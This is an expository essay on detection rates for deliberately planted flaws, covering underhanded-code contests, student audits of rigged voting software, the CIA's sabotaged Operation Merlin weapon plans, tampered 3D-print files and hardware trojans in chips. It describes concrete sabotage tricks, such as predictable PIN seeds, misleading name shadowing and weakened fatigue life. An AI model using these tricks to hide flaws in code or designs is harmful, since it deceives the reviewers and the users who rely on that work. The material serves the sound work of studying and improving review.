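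Flawed programs are easier to suspect in hindsight. Cumings's program is one of the six that Wheeler thought a reader would suspect, but Horn had attributed its flaw to the wrong lines. A reader might well have suspected the program, found and fixed the swapped O and 0, and then approved it even though it still miscounted.

One of Wheeler's measures was to view code in an editor that colours the text. He admitted that he had opened an underhanded program in Python, another programming language, in such an editor and hadn't noticed the colours that revealed the trick. The program relied on a symbol that starts a comment in several languages but not in Python. He concluded that colouring alone is probably not enough.

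He also did not measure false alarms. Many of the entries contained unrelated slips that made gcc issue warnings, and he counted a warning only if it pointed to the planted flaw. A reviewer who didn't know where the flaw was would have had to check every warning. To find out how many false alarms the five measures raise, somebody would have to apply them to honest programs as well. The rule about macros in particular would probably flag a lot of harmless code, since ordinary C programs use macros constantly.

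Entrants in 2004 could not have tested their code against the compiler Wheeler used, gcc 7.5, because it did not exist yet. Horn's rules named versions 2.95 to 3.4. A saboteur today could test code against current tools. Åkesson notes in *Obsessbook*, his page about his 2013 entry, that the code compiles without warnings under two of the nine warning options that Wheeler used.

Åkesson's 2015 entry suggests how the five measures would do against stronger opponents. Judging from the code, four of them would miss it, because the misreading stays inside the proper area of memory, the only macro is a plain constant, and there are no confusing names or trick comments. But one of Wheeler's gcc options warns when a program converts an 8-byte number to a 4-byte one, and it should flag the line in the angle file that scales the vectors, where this happens. The warning would only mention a possible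 loss of precision, so a reviewer could easily dismiss it. A reviewer who asked why the program was using 4-byte numbers at all would be close to finding the flaw.

### Why the contests give no detection rate

The contests show that skilled programmers can write short, readable programs with serious hidden flaws. The organisers did not publish the figures needed to calculate a detection rate: how many reviewers examined each program, how long they spent, and how many found the flaw before anyone told them. The 2015 rules asked for the explanation in a separate file so that the judges could first assess the code without knowing the trick, but Craver's results don't record how often they worked it out.

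Craver writes that he spent some time staring at a very short 2014 entry by Domenico Andriole without finding the bug. It was in the code for downloading the user's profile picture, which Andriole had left out and only mentioned in a comment. A user who hosted the picture could watch for the download. Craver also says that a 2013 entry by Simon Nicolussi still has him confused. In both cases an expert failed despite knowing that the program contained a flaw, but these are two anecdotes from among dozens of entries.

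Horn's explanations come closer to a count of how often a reviewer finds the flaw. His rules let entrants send only their code, the compiler commands and, where it applied, the word "date", so he presumably had to work out most of the tricks himself. Of his 41 explanations, only the one for Cumings clearly names the wrong flaw. That would be an excellent result for a reviewer, but the programs were tiny, he had months available, and he was certain that each one cheated in a known way. Wheeler also mentions that Horn did not score or publish every submission, and the missing ones may include some that nobody could explain.

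Selection is a bigger problem for the Underhanded C Contest. Its website shows winners, runners-up and a few others, and Wheeler had asked for the complete set but not received it when he wrote. A detection rate for winners would be a poor estimate of the rate for typical planted flaws. Every entry was also malicious, so the contest can't be used to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms about sound programs. Reviews of voting-machine code with planted flaws are a better source of counts. Contest entries are also poorly suited to testing AI reviewers, because a language model may have been trained on the programs and their explanations.

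### The attacker's two constraints

Wheeler draws an optimistic conclusion from his study. An attacker has to write code that does one specific wrong thing while looking correct. Wheeler calls this a challenging pair of constraints, and thinks attackers can meet them today mainly because few people use countermeasures. Each easy trick that a tool removes leaves attackers with fewer ways to satisfy both. The countermeasures don't need to be perfect if they raise the risk of exposure enough to deter attackers. He suggests publishing some of them and keeping the details of others private, so that attackers can't test their code against all of them.

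The 2015 results give this argument some support. The entrants had three months and good reason to do well, but many still failed either to make the flaw work or to hide it. Some programs would have accepted a fake only if the host country could corrupt the input, or if the scan contained an absurdly high count. Others used the "not a number" trick but did a risky calculation without first checking for zero, which a careful C programmer would notice. Gregory Stewart's program misbehaved after repeated tests, but it copied a simple list into a complicated structure for no clear reason, which Craver found somewhat suspicious.

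Still, Åkesson satisfied both constraints in 66 lines, and a saboteur needs to succeed only once. The first constraint may also be stricter in a contest than in real life. Craver required a particular wrong answer, under conditions that the host country could create and that would rarely occur by accident. A saboteur who just wants a machine to fail at some point can choose among many more flaws. But a saboteur who expects to keep working with the victim faces a third constraint, because the flaw must also be deniable. How reassuring the argument is therefore depends on what the attacker wants and on the consequences of being caught.

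Real attackers sometimes use simple tricks. In 2003 somebody tried to slip a malicious change into the Linux kernel, and according to Wheeler the change used `=` in place of `==`. Two Obfuscated V entries relied on the same one-character difference, and gcc's warnings caught both.

### Removing tricks from a language, and where that stops working

Solidity is a programming language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The first underhanded-code contest for Solidity took place in 2017, and Wheeler reports that Solidity's developers used the entries to look for weaknesses in the language's design.

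Many entries redefined a name that already had a built-in meaning. In Solidity, `now` stands for the current time, but a programmer could create a variable called `now` with any value, and a reader would probably take it for the time. Solidity's developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest began, and the entries showed that the fix was still incomplete. Another common trick was to send money to a contract in a way that bypassed its accounting code. The lead developer, Christian Reitwiessner, called that problem quite tricky to solve through the language. Wheeler says the developers have since refined the language and its compiler. They could not block every trick, but they could warn about some constructions, make others harder to exploit and tell reviewers what to look for in the rest.

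Simple countermeasures such as compiler warnings work when a flaw depends on a misleading feature of the language. The Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, asked for flawed encryption, and many of its winners exploited highly technical weaknesses in the cryptography. Wheeler did not analyse these entries in detail, so he has no figures for them. But a compiler warning is unlikely to help if the program correctly implements a mathematically weak method. The reviewer has to know that the method is weak, and Wheeler concludes that specialists must review such code in depth. Simple countermeasures could still help these specialists by sparing them the hunt for swapped characters, which leaves more time for the mathematics.

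## Voting-machine code with planted flaws

After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, election officials increasingly adopted machines that stored votes only in a computer's memory, with no paper ballot. If somebody had tampered with a machine's software, a recount would only repeat what the software had recorded. Computer scientists at two American universities tested whether reviewers could catch such tampering. They had flaws planted in small voting programs and warned the reviewers to expect them. Horn also knew that something was wrong in the Obfuscated V Contest, but the organisers of these tests also described how the search worked.

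### Hack-a-Vote

Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, taught computer security using Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting machine program with about 2,000 lines of Java code. A voter types in a PIN issued by an election official, chooses a candidate in each race and confirms the choices. When the election closes, the program shuffles the ballots so that nobody can match them to the order in which people voted, and then counts them.

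In 2003 Wallach's graduate students worked on the voting-machine code in pairs. For two weeks they played dishonest developers paid to rig an election without getting caught. They could plant any kind of flaw, as long as they could explain how it would ruin or bias an election. Each pair then had one week to audit two other pairs' versions, alongside their other work.

Wallach did not let the auditors compare these versions with the original. With a trusted copy of the original, they could have found the changes almost at once using diff, a standard tool that lists every difference between two files. They did remember the original, though, because they had just spent two weeks changing it.

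The students planted four kinds of flaw:

- Changing the count. One version added votes for a particular party, but only on terminals with an ID number above two, because its authors guessed that testers would use at most two terminals. Another version started cheating only after a set number of votes.
- Getting past the PIN check. Some versions accepted a secret PIN. Their authors picked numbers that the program already contained, such as 10, the number of PINs active at one time. In another version, the "Start over" button submitted the ballot before letting the voter begin again.
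- Revealing how people voted. Some versions left out the shuffle or called a shuffle function that did nothing. One pair kept the ballots in their original order and merely gave them new numbers.
- Stopping the machine. In one version, a PIN containing a letter crashed the console that checked PINs, so nobody else could log in.

One pair weakened the random PINs. A program that generates random numbers usually starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The pair used the number of seconds since the start of the hour as the seed, which left only 3,600 possible seeds. A voter who knew two PINs issued close together could work out the seed, predict other PINs and vote again. An official might have noticed PINs disappearing from the console as the voter used them, so the pair made 20 PINs valid at a time but showed only 10 on the console.

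Another pair changed how the program decides whether two votes are for the same candidate. Their version treated two candidates as the same person if one's full name formed the start of the other's. If Ann Lee ran against Ann Leeson, for example, one of them would get both candidates' votes and the other would disappear from the results. Most tests would miss this, since few test ballots contain two such names.

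Several pairs used features of Java to disguise their flaws. When a Java program hits an error, it can jump to separate code that handles the problem. One pair caused an error just after the program had stored a ballot, so the program skipped the step that returns to the PIN screen and the voter could vote again. Another pair named a variable `BallotControl`, which was already the name of a part of the program. An instruction to save the votes then seemed to use the original code but used the pair's own. Zalewski's winning contest entry, with its two variables called t, worked in much the same way.

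### What the students found

Some auditors started with the largest file, and others looked for unusual code. Two pairs audited each version. At least one pair found each flaw except one, and both pairs found about two-thirds of the flaws.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a single pair did. Suppose the class planted 15 flaws. Both pairs of auditors found the same 10, one pair found another 4, and neither found the last. Two pairs looking for 15 flaws have 30 chances to find one, and they succeeded $2 \times 10 + 4 = 24$ times, a detection rate of 80%. The assumed number of flaws makes little difference, since with 30 flaws the rate would be 82%.

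If each pair misses 20% of flaws, independently of the other, both will miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, or 0.6 flaws out of 15. In fact, both pairs missed the same single flaw. So the second pair seems to have helped about as much as an independent reviewer should, although one missed flaw is too few to be sure. All these students had taken the same course and worked on the same program, so they could easily have been prone to missing the same flaws.

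The flaw that all four auditors missed was an extra option that somebody could set when starting the voting terminal. Setting this option disrupted the terminal's connection to the console, which made the terminal unusable.

Auditors sometimes found a flaw without understanding what it did. This happened with the change to how the program compared candidates, although a mistake in the attack may have made it harder to analyse. Thomas and Francillon count a detection only if the analyst shows how the trigger leads to the payload, and by that standard the detection rate would be below 80%. The results also include no count of false alarms. Every version contained planted flaws, so the results don't show how the students would have judged a program without them.

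Wallach was still running the exercise five years later. In *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a Rice University news release, he said that students looking for the changes "will often, but not always, find the hacks". That fits the earlier results, but it is a teacher's summary without numbers.

Wallach thought that auditors are more likely to notice added code than deleted code, according to Youngblood (2008) in *Course investigates vote tampering*, an article in the university's student newspaper. This makes sense, because an auditor can spot odd code by reading it, but to notice that a program never shuffles its ballots, the auditor has to remember that it should. Åkesson's fake-warhead program also depended on a missing line. A reviewer could guard against missing code by first listing everything the program must do and then looking for the code that does each thing.

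### Six experts and 100 lines of Python

Ka-Ping Yee, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a voting program called Pvote that he wanted other people to be able to check. It had only 460 lines of Python, less than a quarter of the length of Hack-a-Vote. Six experts reviewed it in 2007. As part of the review, Yee and David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave them a version with planted flaws to see whether a review could catch a dishonest insider.

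Wagner later turned this test into a public puzzle, and Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces his description of the conditions. He and Yee told the reviewers that a particular 100-line region of one file contained at least one bug. The reviewers could read the rest of the program to see how the parts worked together, but they didn't have to search it. They also received a document that explained in detail why Pvote should be secure and free of bugs.

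Yee's dissertation records three planted bugs, although Wagner's puzzle mentions only one. The reviewers knew only that there was at least one, so after finding a bug they could not know whether to stop looking.

Yee and Wagner were available to answer questions, but they warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. Checking every answer, even simple ones about how Python works, could have wasted a lot of time, so Yee and Wagner promised to tell the truth about any fact that the reviewers could in principle check mechanically or look up in an independent source. This covered questions about the Python language, the text of the program and what the program did when it ran. It did not cover questions such as why the author had written a line in a certain way, because a saboteur could give a false but plausible reason.

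The promise helped the reviewers without making the test much less realistic. A real saboteur would probably tell the truth about most checkable facts anyway, because a lie could expose him. But real reviewers couldn't rely on that, and would have to check at least some of the answers.

Yee and Wagner also chose a bug that logic and accuracy testing, which officials often run before an election, would not expose, so the reviewers had to find it by reading the code. In this testing, officials cast some test ballots, usually with at least one vote for each candidate, and check that the machine records and counts them correctly.

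Wagner published the puzzle without the reviewers' score. He noted that people reviewing the program on their own would find it harder than the original reviewers did, because they couldn't ask questions.

### Why these conditions favoured the reviewers

Both groups of reviewers knew they were looking for sabotage, but most people who review code are not thinking about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on during code review, and only 9 mentioned security, although 105 participants worked on security-sensitive software. After the survey brought up security, 111 said they always considered it.

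Telling reviewers to focus on security can make them much more likely to find vulnerabilities. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code that contained two vulnerabilities. Among those who received no special instructions, 3% found one vulnerability and 21% found the other. Among those told to focus on security, some of whom also received a checklist, the figures were about 46% and 62%. One participant who had not been looking for vulnerabilities said they had concentrated on the code's structure and readability instead.

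The students in Hack-a-Vote knew that each program contained a planted flaw, so their detection rate is weak evidence of how well routine reviews work. Even a reminder to think about security can raise a detection rate from 3% to 46%.

Telling reviewers that code contains a flaw doesn't guarantee that they will find it. In an experiment with code that failed to check its input properly, many developers who had missed the vulnerability found it after researchers told them that it existed, but 60 still could not.

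The students had also just planted flaws in the same program, so they knew where they would have hidden one. The code was clean and well commented, and Wallach's rules barred them from rewriting major parts of it. Pvote favored reviewers even more, since Yee had written it to be easy to check and the bugs came later. A saboteur who designs a program from the beginning could arrange the whole structure around the flaw. Wagner made this point when he distinguished his puzzle from an obfuscated-code contest.

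The students' main disadvantage was time. They had a week for two programs and could not work full-time, so professional auditors might have found more. But being a professional may matter less than one would expect. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three familiar types, such as SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better.

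This result suggests that the developers did worse than the Hack-a-Vote auditors. If each developer had an independent 80% chance of finding each vulnerability, about $0.8^7 = 21\%$ of them, or six out of 30, would have found all seven. The chance that nobody did would be less than one in a thousand. With a 50% chance for each vulnerability, probably none of the 30 would have found all seven. However, the vulnerabilities probably weren't equally hard to find, and a single very difficult one could have produced the same result. The comparison is also between individual developers and pairs of students.

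In that experiment, developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Anyone who hires reviewers and judges them by how many flaws they find may therefore also get many false alarms.

### From 460 lines to a real voting machine

The machines that Americans voted on had far more code than Pvote. In *Prerendered User Interfaces for Higher-Assurance Electronic Voting*, Yee, Wagner and colleagues counted over 31,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, in the main program of Diebold's AccuVote-TS. That is about 67 times as many as in Pvote, or 310 regions of the size that Yee's reviewers had to search.

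The time needed just to read the code might still be reasonable for a machine used to decide elections. Each pair of students read 4,000 lines in a week of part-time work. At that pace, a pair could read the main AccuVote-TS program in about eight weeks.

A flaw can be hard to find because it may depend on several distant pieces of code. A reviewer who divides the program into 310 regions and wants to know how they could affect one another has $310 \times 309 / 2 = 47{,}895$ pairs to consider. In most pairs, the two regions have nothing to do with each other, but somebody has to establish that. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the program's length, so a program ten times as long has about a hundred times as many. Yee and colleagues similarly argue for keeping programs short because small changes can have far-reaching effects and components can interact in unexpected ways.

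An employee of Science Applications International Corporation, which had reviewed Diebold's code, reportedly said that malicious code would be easy to hide in such a large program, with a 99.9% chance that nobody would find it. This was an opinion, and the figure looks far too precise, but the company's experience of reviewing the code gives the opinion some weight. Wallach was similarly pessimistic in *Hack-a-vote*, where he said there was little reason to believe that the official certification of real machines would catch what his students did in class.

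California carried out a much larger review in 2007. Blaze writes in *California voting systems code review now released* that 42 researchers spent two months on systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Some teams read the source code and documents, and others tried to break into the machines. Yee also took part, and co-wrote *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* with seven others (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007).

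The state apparently did not ask these researchers to look for planted flaws. The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems*, a blogger's live notes, records that the review left out the search for malicious code as a needle-in-a-haystack problem. If the notes are right, even a review of this size offered little assurance that nobody had sabotaged the machines, although the researchers might have come across a planted flaw while looking for accidental ones.

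### Reducing what has to be reviewed

Yee's answer was to reduce the amount of code that people have to trust. Yee and colleagues start from two ways of checking software that should turn an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. A reviewer can read the program and confirm that it always calculates $f$, or calculate $f(x)$ independently for the actual input and compare the result with the program's output. The second method has to be repeated every time the program runs, but nobody needs to read the program. It works even if the program's author is a saboteur, as long as the independent calculation is sound.

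The second method is enough for most of an election. If officials publish the anonymous votes, anyone can add them up, so nobody has to trust the program that does the official count. But the method cannot work for the machine in the polling booth, because what the voter touched on the screen has to stay secret, so nobody can later compare it with the recorded vote. People therefore have to review that machine's program, which should be as small as possible.

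Yee and colleagues looked for code they could remove from the voting machine. They estimated that about 14,000 of the 31,000 lines in Diebold's program dealt with the user interface, the text, buttons and boxes on the screen. In their design, officials prepare finished pictures of every screen before the election and put them in a file with a description of which touch leads to which screen. The voting machine then only has to show the pictures, follow the description and record the choices. An early version of the new machine's program took fewer than 300 lines of Python.

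The file with the screens can also contain a planted flaw, such as a misleading label or a screen that appears only after an unusual series of touches. But officials can publish the file in advance, and anyone can try it on a home computer. Yee and colleagues mention a June 2006 primary in Santa Clara County, California, where poll workers discovered that one of the Chinese screens had no "continue" button, so voters could not cast the Chinese ballot. Someone trying out a published file could have noticed this before the election. Trying out the file can miss behaviour with a rare trigger, so Yee and colleagues also proposed a tool that draws the whole file as a diagram of screens and the steps between them. People who can't program could check the diagram on paper.

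They also proposed changing the trusted code as seldom as possible. If a new ballot needs only a new file of screens, reviewers can keep examining the same program from one election to the next. Each change to the program gives a saboteur another chance to plant a flaw and leaves reviewers less time to find it.

Yee also recommended choosing a programming language that makes review easier. Hack-a-Vote supports this, because several of its flaws relied on Java features that let a program behave in ways a reader wouldn't expect. Without those features, the students would have had to hide those flaws elsewhere. But the choice of language can't remove every trick, since Python also has misleading constructions, including the one Wheeler overlooked.

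Pvote also relies on an operating system and a Python interpreter, the program that carries out Python instructions. Its reviewers read neither, and both are much longer than Pvote's 460 lines. Officials must also make sure that the machines run the version the experts approved. The 460 lines are only part of what voters had to trust, though they are where a saboteur could most easily target votes.

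Wallach and his students thought no method of finding flaws was reliable enough for elections. They recommended that each machine print the voter's choices on paper, for the voter to check and officials to count. If the paper is the official record, the count can still be right however many planted flaws the software contains.

This protection depends on people checking the paper. Yee and colleagues raised that problem with an older proposal, in which voters make their choices on one machine and confirm them on a second, simpler one. They thought some voters would only glance at the second machine and see what they expected to see. The first machine could also mislead voters before the confirmation step, for instance by rewording a question so that "yes" meant "no". The second machine would then show the choice the voter had made, even though the voter had wanted the opposite.

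## Flawed nuclear blueprints and altered part files

Few records exist of reviewers examining engineering drawings with planted flaws. One such review took place in 1998 at a US national laboratory, as part of a CIA operation against Iran's nuclear programme.

New York Times journalist James Risen revealed the operation in a 2006 book. More details came out in 2015 at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who was convicted of leaking the operation to Risen. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) filed declassified CIA cables as evidence, and an engineer from the laboratory testified about the review.

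### Operation Merlin

The CIA wanted a Russian émigré engineer, code-named Merlin, to offer Iran the plans for a firing set, one component of a nuclear weapon. The plans would look genuine but contain hidden flaws. CIA officers hoped that Iranian engineers would waste time and money on them, and that any reply would reveal something about Iran's programme.

The genuine design came from a second Russian engineer, who appears in the cables as Human Asset 2. He had designed such components in the Soviet Union, and he helped the laboratory's engineers build a working laboratory model before they introduced the flaws. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who covered the trial (not the Wheeler who studied underhanded code), writes that they spent eight months developing and testing the flaws.

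The engineers had finished by January 1998. The public version of the cable describing the result has a # sign in place of the number of flaws. The Associated Press article *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* mentions "dozens of hidden errors". Some of the flaws were nested, so repairing one could cause another problem, and the engineers themselves had not worked out every combination. They also added a last flaw meant to make the component fail in a weapon even if somebody got the plans to work on paper.

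The CIA also considered plausible deniability. Its officers thought any flaw the Iranians found could be attributed to a lapse in the designer's memory or a peculiarity of the Russian plans.

### A review by people who did not suspect sabotage

Before using the plans, the CIA wanted to know how well the engineers had hidden the flaws and whether somebody could still turn the plans into something that worked. The laboratory gave the plans to a separate team of its own specialists. These specialists are the "red team" in the cables, but they did what is usually the blue team's job, so "evaluation team" is clearer.

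Nobody told the evaluation team about the sabotage, so its members thought they had a genuine Russian design. They had to make a working device from it, and got a partial list of components to save time. Together they had more than 200 years of experience. They presumably had no sound version to compare the plans with, even though colleagues at the same laboratory had built one.

CIA officers heard the results on 13 May 1998 and summarised them two days later in a cable that the U.S. Department of Justice filed as an exhibit. The team had run into serious difficulties, but it had found and fixed some of the flaws, and after three months of intense work it had a working laboratory version. It had not had time to turn this into a form suitable for a weapon, which it expected to be very difficult. The officers thought the remaining flaws would take effect one after another at that stage.

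According to Courthouse News, a legal news service, the engineer who testified in 2015 under the name Walter C. said that the team had found only about 25% of the flaws. If "dozens" means at least 24, the team found at least six planted flaws and missed at least 18.

CIA officers recorded that the work took three months, but Marcy Wheeler writes in *Merlin*, an article on her website emptywheel, that according to her notes Walter C. said five. Both figures could describe the same review, counted from different starting points. The laboratory was about to hand over the plans when CIA officers wrote a cable on 2 February 1998, a little over three months before the results meeting. By Wheeler's timeline, the engineers finished the flaws in late 1997, about five months before the meeting. Three months is probably the better figure for the time the team spent working, since the officers wrote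 it down almost 17 years before the trial.

The officers also wrote that the team never suspected deliberate sabotage. Its members had probably found at least half a dozen planted flaws in a single design, but engineers who receive incomplete plans for an unfamiliar foreign device will probably expect errors, so finding another one is no reason to suspect sabotage.

The 25% is much lower than the roughly 80% in Hack-a-Vote, but those students were looking for planted flaws, while the evaluation team only had to make the device work.

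### Finding the flaws and making the design work

Suppose a saboteur plants 20 flaws in the drawings of a water pump. Five stop the pump from running, and the other 15 make the seals leak or the bearings wear out after several months. A team that has to get the pump running on a test bench will probably find the first five, fix them and stop there. It will then have found 25% of all the flaws, but 100% of the ones that prevented the pump from running. Getting the pump to run gave the team little chance of noticing the other 15.

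Something similar may have happened at the laboratory. CIA officers expected many of the remaining flaws to matter only when somebody tried to build the device into a weapon, which the evaluation team never did. If so, the same experts might have found many more than 25% of the flaws if they had been looking for all of them. The nested flaws make the 25% figure even harder to interpret, because a team may not be able to see one problem until it has solved another.

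Engineers can also remove a flaw without finding it. If they don't like the look of the pump's bearings, they can fit standard ones from a catalogue without knowing that the originals were too weak. A count of flaws found would miss this repair. But a team can find 19 of the 20 flaws and still have a useless pump if the last one is fatal. The percentage of flaws found is therefore a poor guide to whether the repaired design works, and a working prototype doesn't reliably show how many flaws remain.

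The danger for the CIA was that Iran might repair the design. In May 1997, its officers intended to use the plans only after the evaluation team had certified that the design could not work "or be made to work". A year later, the team had made a laboratory version work, but the CIA went ahead with a different assurance. In a July 1999 letter, also among the exhibits from the U.S. Department of Justice, a laboratory official wrote that the design would not materially help its intended user. She assumed that this user already understood the basics and probably had a simple laboratory version of its own, and she pointed out that the laboratory had deliberately left out important details.

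She may have been right that Iran would gain little. But this assurance is weaker than the original one. It depends much less on the planted flaws, and largely on what Iran already knew and what the plans left out. By this standard, the CIA would still have regarded the plans as harmless even if Iran had repeated everything the evaluation team did.

Someone who wants to use a design faces a different danger, because a prototype can work with most of the planted flaws still in it. The CIA officers considered this an advantage because they thought a laboratory success would give the Iranians false confidence and lead them to spend more on the project. When the device kept failing later, they would most likely blame their own lack of experience. A company that tests a prototype of a sabotaged machine could make the same mistake.

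### What the two Russian engineers noticed

Merlin first saw the plans in November 1998, in a San Francisco hotel, and spent about an hour reviewing the technical details. The CIA had decided the year before that its officers should discourage him from thinking the design was flawed.

Merlin soon noticed that the parts list included items that were missing from the drawings. According to Courthouse News, Bob S., the CIA officer who oversaw the operation, testified that Merlin said, "This won't work." Gareth Porter, in *CIA Found No Magic in Operation Merlin*, quotes a stronger version from one of Merlin's FBI interviews, in which Merlin recalled telling the officers that the plans were fake.

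The officers replied that the gap was probably deliberate and checked with the laboratory. Its project manager confirmed that his team had left out the items on purpose. The Iranians were supposed to think that the designer knew these parts were essential but did not know how to make them. Merlin mostly accepted this explanation, but suggested changes to make the package more convincing. The officers may not have followed the details closely. In a November cable, the items are on the parts list but missing from the drawings, while in a December cable they are in the drawings but missing from the parts list.

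Porter argues that the CIA's managers did not know about the mismatch until Merlin spotted it. That is compatible with the laboratory's answer, since its engineers could have planned the mismatch without telling the managers. The engineers could also have made a mistake and then invented a reason for it. The cables don't show which happened, because the only evidence that the mismatch was intentional is the word of the people who made it.

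In his book, Risen wrote that Merlin immediately spotted a flaw. Porter, although very critical of the operation, concludes from the cables and the testimony that Merlin saw a mismatch rather than one of the planted flaws. Merlin could therefore have been right that the plans would not work, even if he had found none of the sabotage. The mismatch may even have protected the planted flaws, because a reviewer who notices something wrong and gets a reasonable explanation may be less inclined to look further.

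Human Asset 2 was better placed to find the flaws because he had supplied the original design and could compare the plans with what he remembered. The CIA planned to use him as a final check. Officially, he would translate technical terms into Russian, but the officers would watch whether he noticed that the plans differed from his instructions. If he did, they would blame a misunderstanding.

Walter C. testified that the plans had looked credible to Human Asset 2, according to emptywheel. But the article also cites a November 1998 cable about other "minor details" that both Russians had noticed or questioned. The cable doesn't identify these details, which may have been planted flaws, drafting errors or misunderstandings. The CIA and the laboratory agreed not to change the plans unless a serious discrepancy came up.

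The parts list was also in English, even though the plans were supposed to come from Russian engineers. Merlin testified that he would have preferred a Russian list. According to Marcy Wheeler, Walter C. admitted in cross-examination that he had never seen a Russian schematic with an English parts list. A reader could notice this and doubt the plans' origin without understanding any of the engineering.

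### How reliable the 25% figure is

Walter C. had reasons to give a low figure. He appears to be the "Mr C." who managed the project at the laboratory, so he was describing how well his own team had hidden its flaws. He also testified for the prosecution, which wanted to rebut Risen's suggestion that the plans could have helped Iran. He may still have been right, but nobody outside the project can check the figure, because the list of flaws and the rules for deciding whether the evaluation team had found one are secret. The rules matter because the team might have fixed a symptom without understanding its cause, which Thomas and Francillon would not count as a detection.

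The evidence that the team got a laboratory version to work is stronger. CIA officers recorded the result at the time, and they had little reason to invent it, because a working version made it harder to convince their superiors that the plans would not help Iran.

Much of the remaining detail comes from Marcy Wheeler and Porter, who both thought the operation was badly conceived. Wheeler's notes do, however, agree with the Courthouse News report on the 25%. She mainly criticizes the operation's assumptions. The planners expected Russian scientists to help Iran, yet when the laboratory checked whether the plans fell under export controls, one of its officials called the possibility that Iran could obtain the missing specifications "very remote". Wheeler points out on emptywheel that it is hard to see how the official could be so sure of this if Russian engineers were helping.

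The CIA answered that the evaluation team included some of the world's best experts on the technology, so Iran would have much more trouble than the team did, even with Russian help. This is plausible, but Iran would also have had more time. Bob S. thought Iran could have needed three to five years to study the plans and develop the device. The review doesn't show how a less experienced team would have done with several years instead of three months.

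The operation itself did not settle the question either. In early 2000 Merlin left the plans in the mailbox of Iran's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, and the Iranians never contacted him. According to a CIA cable quoted by Porter, the mission sent the package on to Iran, but there is no public evidence of what happened to it there.

The 25% figure therefore comes from one team, one design and one witness with a stake in the matter, so any calculation that uses it can only be rough. It is also little evidence of how experts would do if they expected sabotage. But the review shows that highly experienced engineers can work on a sabotaged design for months, fix several planted flaws and still believe it was made in good faith.

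### Altered files for 3D-printed parts

In Operation Merlin, the people who drew the plans planted the flaws themselves. A saboteur can also alter someone else's design before it reaches the machine that makes the part. A 3D printer builds parts from a digital file, so changing the file can be enough to weaken every part printed from it.

*dr0wned* (2016) demonstrated such an attack on a drone with four propellers. The researchers broke into a computer, altered the design file for a propeller, printed the propeller and fitted it to the drone, which fell from the sky. According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), they got in through an unpatched security hole in an old version of WinRAR, a file-compression program, on the computer that controlled the printer. The survey also lists work by Sturm and colleagues on sabotage through tampered data.

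The *dr0wned* experiment demonstrated an attack but didn't test inspectors, so it doesn't yield a detection rate. It does show why inspection can be difficult. The researchers reduced the propeller's fatigue life, which is how much repeated stress it can take before it breaks, and a part with a short fatigue life can still be strong enough when it is new.

For example, suppose a bracket should survive 10 million loads, but somebody has altered its file so that it breaks after 5 million. An inspector who loads the bracket once, up to its rated limit, will see nothing wrong. A machine that applies ten loads a second would need almost six days to break it, and more than 11 days to confirm that a sound bracket lasts as long as it should. If the saboteur instead makes the bracket break after 50,000 loads, the same machine will expose the flaw in less than an hour and a half.

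If the flaw is in the file, every bracket printed from it should have the same weakness, so inspectors can test one to destruction and learn something about the others. They could not do this with a random defect in a single print. They still have to work out why the bracket broke, because poor material or a badly adjusted printer could also cause an early failure. Someone who wrongly blames the material might replace it and print the same flawed bracket again.

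Checking the file is usually much easier than testing the part, because the designer still has a trusted original and a computer can quickly compare the two files. But the comparison has to cover the file the printer uses. An attacker who controls the printer's computer, as in *dr0wned*, could show the inspector the original and print the altered version. To rule this out, inspectors would have to compare the finished part with the original design, for instance by measuring it and scanning its interior.

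Comparing a file with the original does not help if the original already contains the flaw, as it allegedly did with Dual EC. In Operation Merlin, the evaluation team would have needed the genuine design for comparison, but the engineers who had it had planted the flaws.

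## Finished chips compared with their plans

Most companies that design chips send the layout to another company's factory and get finished chips back. Like the designer of a 3D-printed part, they can check the product against their original file. But a chip can contain a million parts too small to see without a very good microscope.

Designers first write a source description, which states in a kind of programming language what the circuit should do. Software turns this into a netlist, then works out where every gate and wire should go. The result is the layout, a detailed drawing of each layer of the chip. A factory called a foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit on silicon. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) note in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that a dishonest employee, a hacker or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks could alter the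 design, the foundry could alter the chip during manufacture, and somebody could swap the chip for a copy during assembly or shipping. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) add in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that an attacker could intercept the layout file on its way to the foundry or break into the foundry's storage. If the change comes after the company has approved its layout, that layout can serve as a trusted reference.

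### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of comparison on four real chips. They came from the manufacturing generations known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means smaller parts. Each chip consists mainly of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Filler cells, which perform no logical operation, occupy the gaps.

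The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four imitated adding a logic cell where the layout showed only filler, and six imitated replacing a logic cell with one of another type. The blue team had the layout files and the chips but, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, did not know exactly what to look for or where.

They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer, where the cells are. Then they took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope, joined them together and lined them up with the layout. Lining them up was difficult because small errors in joining the pictures had bent the whole image into a slight trapezoid. Once they had corrected for that, software could cut out the picture of each cell and check it against its label in the layout.

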